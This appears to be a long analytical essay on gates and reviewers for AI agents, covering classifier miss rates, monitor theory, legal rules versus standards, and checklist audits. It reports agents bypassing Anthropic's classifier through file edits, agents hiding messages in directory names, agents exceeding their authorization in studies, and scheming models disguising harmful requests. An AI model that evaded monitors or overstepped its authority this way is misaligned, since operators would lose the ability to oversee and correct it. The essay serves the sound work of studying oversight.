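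The agent's file edits bypassed the classifier, though the agent didn't mean to evade anything. In one example, auto mode blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job but allowed an edit that removed the same job from a file listing all the jobs. Agents often made such edits because they couldn't find the proper command. Anthropic exempts project files from the classifier because users can review and undo edits through version control. This is reasonable for ordinary source code but works less well where a file controls a live system, as in the test and in teams that manage their infrastructure through such files.

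The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. The two tests counted misses differently. Anthropic's sample contained actions that somebody had noticed and considered dangerous, while Ji and colleagues counted any action on a target that wasn't on the list, even if the command looked routine.

The classifier also lacked facts it needed. In one task, the user had authorized the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. If the user asks only to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", both names seem to fit. The agent would learn who owns each job from its lookups, but Anthropic withholds those results from the classifier.

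The false alarms support this explanation. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it reviewed. Across the four chores, it allowed 68% of authorized actions and 70% of unauthorized ones, so its approval carried almost no information about whether the target was authorized. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to how drastic a command looks. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, though differences between the chores explain part of that gap.

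The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without permission checks and 42 with auto mode. Ji and colleagues stress that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The 17% figure is a better guide to conspicuous overreach, while the 81% figure is a better guide to vague requests on shared systems where many things have similar names.

### What later versions changed

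The 81% figure describes auto mode as of April 2026. The default classifier has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists many new block rules, some of which apply to tasks in the stress test. For example, auto mode now blocks commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named.

To protect the gates that code has to pass, other new rules bar the agent from merging pull requests that no person has approved, approving its own pull requests, or disabling CI checks. Early versions of auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch, but it now allows them by default, so a team that wants those changes reviewed has to require review on the hosting platform.

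Anthropic also gives the classifier more facts. Before running a command that could destroy unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to be pushed to a public or a private repository, since a push that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

These additions came partly from work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. The attacks included a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably isn't limited to the examples it was shown.

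*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a version from this autumn, notes that permitted file operations in the working folder still skip the classifier. OpenAI has also changed its reviewer, shipping safer defaults in August for models with strong hacking abilities, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026).

### When the reviewer misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the force-push or deletion as dangerous but then classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one example the user had said "Clean up the PR", which is a real instruction about the right pull request but doesn't mention overwriting its history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by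 rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The software that runs the command still applies a mechanical control, since it checks only whether the classifier returned "allow". The classifier's output can therefore produce a false pass. With manual prompts, a false pass occurs when a user clicks "yes" without reading, but in auto mode it can occur without the user ever considering the action, because the classifier treated words that resembled consent as approval.

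When one agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized even if the first agent made it up. Anthropic has the classifier check the assignment before the second agent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison. The classifier checks again when the second agent returns its work.

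Auto mode gives great weight to what the user says. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, set out to record auto mode's verdicts on particular actions. Auto mode allowed every action that the user's message told the agent to take, so the study moved the instructions to the agent's standing instructions. Users are entitled to ask for risky things, and a reviewer that ignored their requests would be useless. But the result suggests that auto mode offers little protection to people who ask for something without understanding it.

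Anthropic has since made its definition of consent stricter. To lift a block, the user now has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Anthropic says, for example, that "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The stricter definition should prevent some of the misreadings, but also cause more interruptions for users who thought they had already said yes.

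Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces these by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to last.

A fixed rule that requires a permission prompt for every command beginning with "git push" doesn't apply if the agent puts an option between the two words. The classifier can recognize that command as a push, but it may no longer have the message that forbade pushing.

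### Adding a person to the reviewer

A cautious team might keep the reviewer and also ask a person. In the planted-command study, the 6 extra commands that testers caught would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053), but the user would again have to answer every prompt.

The testers' inattention limited the gain much more than the overlap between their mistakes and the classifier's. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6, and the total would still have been only 90.5%. A person who caught 60% of those misses would raise the total to about 96%.

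It also matters whether the person can overrule the classifier. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked, so if they had had the final say on those commands, only 137 of the 1,053 (13%) would have stayed blocked. Auto mode gives users a similar say when it returns to manual prompts after repeated refusals. People may well look harder at an action that a classifier has just refused, but the study didn't test that. Until that is tested, it is safer to let people add blocks but not remove them.

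### What the developers don't promise

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. A fixed rule gives a known answer to a given command, whereas a model's answer can depend on wording and context. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to ever provide deterministic guarantees. Testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused.

Retries increase the risk, as they do at any gate. With a 17% miss rate, three independent attempts have a 43% chance of getting at least one harmful action through. Stopping the agent after repeated refusals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checks every action.

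OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Anthropic's classifier can still block a dangerous command from a model that hides its reasoning, because it judges the action and ignores the model's explanation. It is less effective when the harm comes from a series of steps that each look ordinary. Both systems also let agents edit a project's code without review, so a harmful change may go unchecked until someone examines the pull request.

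## Which intentions can be written as rules and which need human judgment

If a fixed rule would do, there is little reason to take up a person's time or to use a model-based reviewer, whose errors are hard to predict. Computer scientists have proved results about which policies a program can enforce, and legal theorists have long argued about how much lawmakers can settle in advance. Both fields help to show which intentions behind deployment gates can be written as rules and which need judgment.

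### What a monitor can stop

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it before any step that would break the policy. Firewalls and most access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if one run of the program is enough to reveal a violation, the violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later can make up for it.

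One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, and after that it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message. The same rule could stop the invoice agent from sending anything after it opened a customer's records.

A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce "every complaint eventually gets an answer", because an unanswered complaint might still get an answer tomorrow. With a 48-hour deadline, the violation happens at a definite time, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because the deadline passes even if the agent is halted. The monitor also can't force anyone to act. It can block a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller can simply do nothing. Later researchers showed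 that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more.

A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy than the one people want. The ban on sending after reading is often an example, because people usually just want to keep the file's contents private. The ban stops the contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. At the extreme, a monitor that permits nothing satisfies every policy of this kind but prevents all work.

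Schneider adds two practical conditions. First, the rule has to cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. This is hard for a rule against sending messages, for example, because a large system may have obscure ways to send one. OpenAI's agents found one when they put messages in directory names. Second, the program must not be able to alter the monitor's memory or input, because it could then defeat the monitor.

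### What a single run can't show

Some policies concern how a system's possible runs relate to each other. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a program that prints 0, 1 or a secret bit, and chooses among them unpredictably. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A replacement program that always prints the secret would break this policy, even though the original program could have produced each of the same printouts. To find the leak, an investigator has to compare runs with different secrets.

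The same is true of averages. If a company promises a mean response time below one second over all runs, a single four-second response doesn't by itself break the promise. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on all the other response times.

When people require approval for a change, they want the reviewer's answer to depend on the change. A reviewer who approves everything and one who reads carefully will both approve a good change. They would respond differently to a bad one, but even a complete log of the good change's approval doesn't show that. A rule that examines one approval at a time therefore can't establish that a reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones, though a record of the reviewer's decisions on many changes can provide evidence.

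### Acting for a purpose

Privacy rules often limit what people may use information for. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospital staff may use a patient's records for treatment but not for gossip. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing tried to define such limits precisely enough for a computer to audit compliance with them. They concluded that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails.

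To make this exact, they give each purpose a score r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. A person acting only for that purpose follows a plan that maximizes the expected total

E[r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …]

and contains no redundant steps. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later results count for less.

In their example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his own private practice, which offers a special analysis. He says he did it for treatment, but he also earns money from the referral. In the auditor's model, the X-ray settles the diagnosis at once 90% of the time, and a diagnosis is worth 12 points. If the physician sends the record anyway, he delays the diagnosis by a step, which lowers its value from 12γ to 12γ². A physician who cared only about treatment wouldn't do that, so a log showing this sequence proves a violation.

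In the other 10% of cases, the physician needs the outside analysis to reach a diagnosis. A physician would then send the record whether they cared only about the patient or only about the fee. The log is the same either way, which gives a dishonest physician what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

An audit of purpose can therefore prove only violations or only compliance, depending on whether the rule limits use to a purpose or forbids one. Under "only for treatment", a log that fits no treatment plan proves a violation, but proving compliance is "practically impossible" because some other purpose will usually fit the same actions. Under "never for profit", a log that fits no profitable plan proves compliance, but a log that fits one doesn't prove a violation.

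Even the proof of a violation depends on the auditor's model. Someone has to estimate how much a second opinion improves a diagnosis, and if that estimate is zero when the true improvement is small, the audit will wrongly find an honest physician guilty. The method also compares people with an ideal planner, so a well-meaning but disorganized physician could look guilty.

The definition matches how people use the word "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues asked 187 people about a case worker who shared a patient's record under a policy that allowed sharing only for treatment. The table gives the proportion who said the case worker had obeyed the policy.

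| Goal of the case worker's plan | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | 97% | 95% |
| To cut the hospital's costs | 24% | 17% |

The people surveyed gave the plan far more weight than the result. However, the survey told them what the plan was, which may have led them to give it more weight. An auditor usually has to infer the plan.

An AI agent can act for the right purpose and still exceed its authority. In the study by Cao and colleagues, an email-writing agent searched a manager's mailbox to improve the draft its user had asked for. Under the planning definition, the search may well have been for the purpose of the task, because it could make the result better, but it was still unauthorized. Cao and colleagues derive an agent's limits partly from "implicit professional norms", which people rarely state when they hand over a task. Even an auditor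 who knew for certain what the agent was trying to do would still have to judge whether the user would have minded.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawmakers also have to write rules for cases they haven't seen. In a lecture published in 1958, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

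Lon Fuller disagreed with Hart even about the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked what Hart would do if some residents wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle on any definition, but a judge has to consider what the rule is for to decide whether it was meant to keep this one out.

A mechanical control handles both kinds of case poorly. Its list of vehicles either includes roller skates or doesn't, so it can't treat them as a doubtful case, and it will turn away the memorial without anyone considering what the rule was meant to protect. But a control that stopped every car and left only skates and memorials to a person would still save the park keeper a lot of work.

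Hart later explained why a longer list wouldn't solve the problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he wrote that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that at some point it becomes uncertain how they apply. He gave two reasons besides the vagueness of language. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because of this, they haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles had chosen peace and quiet over cars, but hadn't considered whether to choose it over a child's electric toy car. When that question comes up, somebody has to make a new choice, because the original intention doesn't settle it.

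A lawmaker can avoid this by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all. Hart objects that this settles future cases "in the dark". People who write a release rule for chatbots may unintentionally also settle what happens to a model that controls a robot.

Hart thought that rules work well over wide areas of life. A rule against killing is possible because very few circumstances change how people see a killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. The situations that call for careful driving, however, vary too much to list. "Stop, look and listen" is usually good advice, but not for someone driving a dying man to hospital. The law therefore requires "due care" and leaves courts to decide what that meant in a given case. Rules also work when the choice is arbitrary but everyone needs to make the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on.

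### What rules and standards cost

Lawyers call a requirement such as "due care" a standard. A rule's content is set before people act, but they learn exactly what a standard demands only when somebody applies it to their case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

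Rules suit decisions that come up often. Suppose a team needs 40 hours to write and test a rule for a certain kind of change, but only 2 hours to agree on a standard. The computer applies the rule without using any staff time, while a reviewer needs 10 minutes to apply the standard to each change. The rule takes 38 hours, or 2,280 minutes, longer to set up, so it starts saving time overall after 228 changes.

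If the rule gets an extra 2% of changes wrong and each mistake wastes 5 hours, the mistakes add an average of 6 minutes per change. The rule then saves only 4 minutes per change and takes 570 changes to break even. If the extra mistakes add more than 10 minutes per change, the rule never breaks even. This is one reason a merge gate, which handles thousands of similar changes, can rely on rules more heavily than a release gate, which handles a few models a year that differ in important ways.

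Companies can also manipulate rules and standards in different ways. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses a regulator that watches how companies behave before it decides what a standard requires. A company that is large relative to its market will choose its behaviour partly to influence that decision, but it can't influence a rule fixed in advance this way. For example, an AI developer could do little outside testing in the hope that regulators will conclude that testing is expensive and require less of it. But when a rule is fixed in advance, the company knows what it requires and can look for the cheapest way to satisfy it.

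### How people weigh wording against purpose

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable for violating a law's perceived intention even when that person has not technically broken it. Many people asked to judge compliance would therefore probably blame an agent that split a payment to stay under a limit.

Whether someone broke a rule is a separate question from whether they are to blame, though, and the rule's wording often counts for more than its purpose in deciding whether it was broken. In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under rules such as "no shoes in the house", which the owner had made to keep the floor clean. They called it a violation about 62% of the time when someone broke only the wording, for example by trying on brand-new shoes, and about 22% of the time when someone defeated only the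 purpose, for example by walking in with muddy bare feet. In a later experiment, the difference disappeared among people who weren't also asked whether the person was to blame. In a survey experiment in 15 countries, people also mostly went by the wording, and legal experts did so more than others.

These experiments concerned shoes and vehicles, and code reviewers may behave differently. But the results suggest that "Does this change comply?" is ambiguous. One reviewer may answer it by checking the rule's wording and another by considering its purpose. A form with separate questions about wording and purpose would at least show which one the reviewer had considered.

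### Four tests for an intention

The formal results and the legal theory suggest four questions to ask before turning an intention into a mechanical control.

- Can recorded events show a violation? If the intention concerns what somebody understood, or would have done in another case, a log of this case won't settle it.
- Does someone other than the gated party produce the record? An agent that writes its own test results is in the position of Schneider's program that can alter its monitor.
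- Can the team list the exceptions in advance? If they are few and simple, as with killing, a rule can work. If they depend on circumstances nobody has seen yet, a rule will often be wrong about them.
- Does the rule still hold when someone searches for ways to satisfy it? A rule that careful people happen to meet may be easy to meet without care.

An intention that passes all four is a good candidate for full automation. The table applies them to eight common intentions, ordered from easiest to hardest to formalize. The answers assume a competent team with ordinary tools.

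| Intention | Recorded events show a violation? | Independent record? | Exceptions listable? | Holds under search? | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code that runs is the code a colleague approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule |
| Nobody ever deletes the backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers every route | Rule |
| Spending stays low and actions can be undone | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rule, with a person for exceptions |
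| Two different people approve | Yes, if the company links accounts to people | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rule for identity, a person for independence |
| Specified behaviour still works | For tested cases | Only if the author can't change the tests | Partly | Partly | Rule as a minimum, a person for the tests |
| The agent stays within its task's purpose | Sometimes | For actions, not for reasons | No | No | Judgment, inside fixed limits |
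| The evidence for safety is adequate | Only if evidence is missing | Often not | No | No | Judgment |
| A new risk is acceptable | No | No | No | No | Accountable people |

Artifact identity, the intention in the top row, is easy to write as a rule because of cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash, not even an agent that searches for a very long time.

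Absolute prohibitions fit Schneider's conditions well, since one deletion is a violation and nothing undoes it. But it is hard to cover every route to a deletion. An agent barred from the delete command might shorten the storage period to zero days, and the storage system would then remove the backups itself. A team can protect itself better by restricting changes to the backups than by listing forbidden commands. Ibrahim and Li recommend this approach for agents generally, because a company can at least list what it owns. Their example is an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. They also require each delegation from one agent to another to be narrower than the last, which a machine can check without knowing the task.

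Spending limits need to apply to a cumulative total so that they catch split payments. Reversibility is harder to write as a rule, because whether someone can undo an action depends on later events. A deleted file is recoverable only while a copy exists, and an email cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it. A team can often make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days and holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The rule then only has to enforce the delay, not predict whether the action can be undone.

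A rule that forbids changes to specified behaviour will sometimes block an improvement people asked for. Suppose the team had saved the invoice page's old output and required every new version to reproduce it. The saved output lacks each customer's last invoice, so the correct fix would fail the check. Software can list every difference between the old and new output, but a person has to say which differences the team wanted.

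A machine can enforce limits on a task's purpose once someone has written them down for that task. Cao and colleagues detected overreach by comparing each of an agent's actions with a list of forbidden actions written for the task. But writing such a list for every request would often take longer than doing the work, and the list would miss whatever its writer hadn't thought of.

The last two rows differ in what is missing. When METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, the main question was how much the tests revealed about the models, which more research could help answer. Whether to accept a new risk can remain open even when everyone agrees on the facts, because it depends on what people are willing to give up. Hart's toy car is the same kind of case. A company that has written "severe harm" into its framework has decided that mass death counts,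 but perhaps not whether making a million users slightly more dependent on a model does.

An intention that needs human judgment now can become a rule later. Hart observed that courts gradually turn a vague standard into something close to a set of rules by treating their earlier decisions as precedents. A team can do the same by recording why reviewers refused changes. If reviewers have refused thirty changes for the same describable reason and never regretted it, that reason can probably become a rule.

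### One requirement, clause by clause

Most requirements mix parts that a machine can check with parts that it can't. Suppose an AI company adopts the rule "no change to a production model without competent independent review". A machine couldn't enforce this rule as written, but most of its parts can be turned into usable automated checks.

| Clause | Rule a machine can enforce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
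| "change" | Any difference in the fingerprint of the model's weights, prompt, tools or safety filters counts. | Whether something outside the fingerprint, such as a database the model searches, also alters its behaviour |
| "production model" | The requirement covers any version that people outside the company can use, whatever its label. | Whether a large internal trial deserves the same care |
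| "no … without" | The approval must be on file before the servers load the new version. | Almost nothing |
| "competent" | The reviewer passed the company's qualification for the affected part within the past year. | Whether the qualification covers what is new in this change |
| "independent" | The reviewer didn't write the change or start an agent that did, and she has a different manager from those who did. | Whether she has a stake in the result, and whether all her information comes from the author |
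| "review" | She opened the differences and the test results and wrote down her reasons. | Whether she examined and understood them |

The enforceable parts combine into one condition. Let h be the fingerprint of a version, Q(h) the set of people qualified to review it, and A(h) the set of people who wrote it, started an agent that wrote it, or share a manager with someone who did. The servers may load h at time t only if there is a person p and an earlier time s such that

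approved(p, h, s) and p ∈ Q(h) and p ∉ A(h),

p had opened the required material and recorded reasons by time s, and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. A monitor can enforce this, because a violation is a single event, the loading of a version that lacks a valid approval. The company has to maintain the lists of qualified people and managers, and the author must not be able to edit them.

The condition works reasonably well in emergencies. If a new version misbehaves, the company can return to the old one immediately, because the old fingerprint is already approved. But OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's flattery was to write new instructions late on a Sunday night, and the condition would have delayed that change until a qualified outsider could approve it. The company would have to decide beforehand whether to allow such a change and review it the next morning. If it does, people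 will probably call more changes emergencies.

Suppose an agent shortens a customer service chatbot's prompt to save money and removes a sentence that tells the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know a delivery date. A qualified engineer from another team opens the diff and the test results, writes "shorter, same behaviour, tests pass", and approves the change. The approval meets every mechanical condition. But the company got the review it wanted only if she noticed the missing sentence and thought about the customers who would now get invented dates.

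*Privacy through Accountability* offers a precedent for dividing a requirement like this. It describes an algorithm that checks records against a complete formal version of HIPAA's privacy rule. The algorithm decides some clauses by itself, such as those about timing, and returns the clauses about purposes and beliefs as a "residual policy", which people have to check by other means.

For the chatbot, the residual would be three questions: does the engineer know enough about this kind of change, does she have a reason to want it approved, and did she work out what the removed sentence did? Someone other than the engineer should answer the first two, because a person who doesn't understand a change may not realize it. Listing these questions separately also makes it harder to mistake passing the automated checks for meeting the whole requirement. However, people may treat the questions as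 boxes to tick too, which would add another record that could be false.

### If people judge badly too

Human judgment may be no better than a rule at carrying out an intention. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so putting a person in charge doesn't by itself make an intention safe. We can't infer how well people will apply an intention from the fact that a rule can't capture it.

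A crude rule is sometimes better than human judgment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are bad. A rule lets 20 of the bad ones through and blocks 50 good ones, for 70 errors. A tired reviewer lets 40 bad ones through and blocks 45 good ones, for 85 errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the team should use the rule, even though it ignores details the reviewer might notice.

That comparison holds only while authors behave as before. If agents learn what the rule accepts and get 60 bad changes through, the rule makes 110 errors, and the reviewer becomes the better choice unless the agents learn to fool her too. A person's mistakes are less regular than a rule's, so they are harder to exploit, although a reviewer who approves nearly everything is easy to exploit.

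A team that trusts neither the rule nor the reviewer can also forbid the action. If nobody can say in advance when an agent may change production permissions, and the people on call approve whatever it requests, the team can stop agents from changing them at all. The prohibition will block some useful work, but it replaces a question that needs judgment with one near the top of the table. The team can relax it later if the blocked work turns out to matter.

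Where human judgment is unavoidable, rules can still improve it by handling the checks that don't require it. A reviewer who no longer has to check fingerprints, account names and spending totals has more time to notice that a sentence is missing from the prompt, though she may not use the time that way.

### Whether better models will take over the rest

The other objection is that fewer intentions will need human judgment as models improve. This is already happening to some extent, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewer models handle cases that a fixed rule can't. A better model will presumably misread users' requests less often, and it may notice that a removed sentence was important even if a hurried engineer wouldn't.

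However, more capable models don't necessarily respect limits better. Cao and colleagues tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest of which has about 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. The largest exceeded its authorization in 43% of runs, the smallest in 45%, and a mid-sized model, which did worst, in 61%. These models were doing the tasks, and a model might be better at judging another's overreach than at avoiding its own. Still, the figures give no reason to expect that increasing size alone will eliminate the problem.

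The proof about identical records applies to better models too, but a more capable reviewer can add more facts to the record. It might ask the user which branches to delete, run the old and new prompts on a thousand customer questions, or interview the engineer about the sentence she let go. So some intentions that need a person today will become checkable. The adequacy of evidence is likely to be one of them, since much of judging it is finding gaps in an argument.

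Deciding whether a new risk is acceptable is different because nobody has made that choice yet. A model could predict, perhaps accurately, what a company's board or the public would choose if they thought about it. People might then let the model decide, as they now let trustees and officials decide for them. But accurate predictions alone don't give the model authority to decide. People would have to grant it that authority, and someone would have to be accountable for doing so.

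## How to find out whether a gate still serves its purpose

Once a team has divided a requirement between machines and people, it has to find out whether the arrangement works. Many teams already track compliance, the share of changes that met the gate's condition:

compliance = (sound passes + false passes) / all changes that went ahead

A low compliance rate shows that some changes skipped the gate, but a high rate is much less informative because wrongly approved changes raise it as much as rightly approved ones. If 1,000 changes went live last quarter with an approval on file for each, compliance was 100% whether reviewers read all of the changes or none.

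### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have argued about this problem for more than a decade. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist asks a team to pause before the patient goes to sleep, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms things like the patient's identity and how much blood loss to prepare for. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studies patient safety, explains in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety, which a ticked box can't record.

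*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported large improvements after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Ontario, Canada, then told its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. The hospitals reported 92% compliance for the preceding three months and at least 98% afterwards. At each hospital, a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically determined whether the team had completed the checklist.

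*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
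| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |

Ontario's rates started lower partly because most of its operations were day surgery. Neither of its decreases was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase. This range excludes anything close to the near-halving in the earlier study, but not a modest benefit.

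Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, objected in *When checklists work and when they don’t* that the Ontario study was too small to settle whether the 9% fall in deaths was real, since it included many eye operations that almost nobody dies from. But deaths among inpatients, who face more risk, fell by a similar proportion (from 1.71% to 1.58%), and that wasn't significant either. He also thought three months was too soon to expect results.

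His best objection is that nobody measured whether Ontario's surgical teams really used the checklist. He compares this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in 9% of cases.

Urbach and colleagues accept poor adherence as one possible explanation. Another is that the 2009 study exaggerated the benefit, because it had no control group and people may work better when they know someone is studying them. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 paper by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, presents both sides. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, though there was no clear effect across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande credit the programme,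 but Urbach and Dimick reply that hospitals that finish such programmes differ from the rest in other ways.

How much the checklist helps is still unsettled, and the compliance figures can't settle it. Ontario could have seen a reported rate of 98% if teams had ticked the boxes on a good checklist without using it, or if they had faithfully used a useless one. Records can also overstate compliance. For 45 video-recorded operations, the medical records listed 89% of checklist items as completed, while the videos showed 47%.

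### Planted cases

A team can test how its reviewers respond to bad changes by planting a change with a known fault among the ordinary ones and recording whether the reviewer objects. Anthropic used this method on permission prompts in its planted-command study.

Surgeons at a German hospital tested the check before the first incision by secretly getting one item wrong, such as the patient's name, an allergy or the side of the body. They did this in 120 of 1,800 children's operations over 16 months. The teams went through every element of the procedure in all 120 cases, so compliance was 100%, but somebody spoke up in only 65 (54%). Teams caught 77% of the wrong genders and 30% of the wrong ages. When nobody objected, the surgeon corrected the error before continuing.

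Trainee surgeons and medical students made only about 7% of the reports. Some may have noticed an error but kept quiet in front of a senior surgeon, so a planted case can show that a gate missed a fault but not why.

The invoice team could plant a fix that shows customers each other's invoices. The merge system would have to block that version even if a reviewer approved it, and somebody would have to tell the reviewer afterwards. Planted cases take up reviewers' time and probably some of their goodwill, so most teams will plant too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If a team plants one a month and reviewers catch 6 of 12 in a year, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 25% and 75%.

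Planted cases can also show whether a remedy worked. *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist* describes simulations in which teams went ahead despite a planted error in three scenarios before checklist training and in none afterward. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

People sometimes handle planted errors better than their compliance with a checking procedure would suggest. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which the typical participant found or avoided 6 of 8 planted errors and hazards but carried out only 1 of the 7 steps in the official double check. Participants were presumably looking for errors because the exercise was about drug safety, so they may have done better than they would on a ward. Still, a manager who looked only at the double check would have thought they were doing badly.

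Planting faults stops being a useful test when the team keeps reusing the same few, because reviewers learn to recognize them and can go on skimming everything else. A model-based reviewer might also recognize a test. Even a varied set of planted faults includes only those that somebody thought of.

### Random audits

To find real false passes, an auditor can draw changes at random from those that passed and examine each one afresh. Suppose a share p of the passed changes defeat the gate's purpose, and the auditor recognizes such a change with probability d. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

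1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

In the table, 1% of passed changes defeat the gate's purpose. The last row is for a hypothetical auditor as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of the planted commands.

| Share of false passes the auditor recognizes | Chance of finding at least one in 300 changes | Changes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 34% | 2,202 |

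An audit that finds no false passes is weaker evidence when the auditor can miss them. After 300 clean results from an auditor who catches every false pass, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of false passes is below about 1%. If the auditor catches only half of them, the limit is about 2%.

The audit mainly takes skilled people's time. At half an hour per change, 300 changes take 150 hours. The team can save much of that time if it knows which changes are most likely to be false passes. If all the false passes are among the riskiest tenth of changes, the rate there is 10%, and a perfect auditor needs to check only 29 changes from that group for a 95% chance of finding one. But the team would learn nothing about the other nine-tenths, so it should also audit a random sample of those.

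An auditor who reads the original approval first may just agree with it. The team can check for this by planting known false passes in the sample. If she recognizes 10 of 20 planted ones and finds 3 real ones among 300 changes, the best estimate of the true false-pass rate is 3/300 ÷ 0.5, or 2%. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small.

Audits also work better on finished work than on work in progress. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that operating teams at a Swiss academic hospital fulfilled nearly every item at least 96% of the time while researchers watched, but in 21% of the observations somebody openly acknowledged the observers. The teams may have been just as careful on other days, but the researchers couldn't tell. Auditing last month's code reviews avoids this problem because the reviewers can't go back and read the changes more carefully.

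### Outcomes after release

Tracking outcomes can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant or audit for. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery this way. But users are exposed to such faults before anyone finds them.

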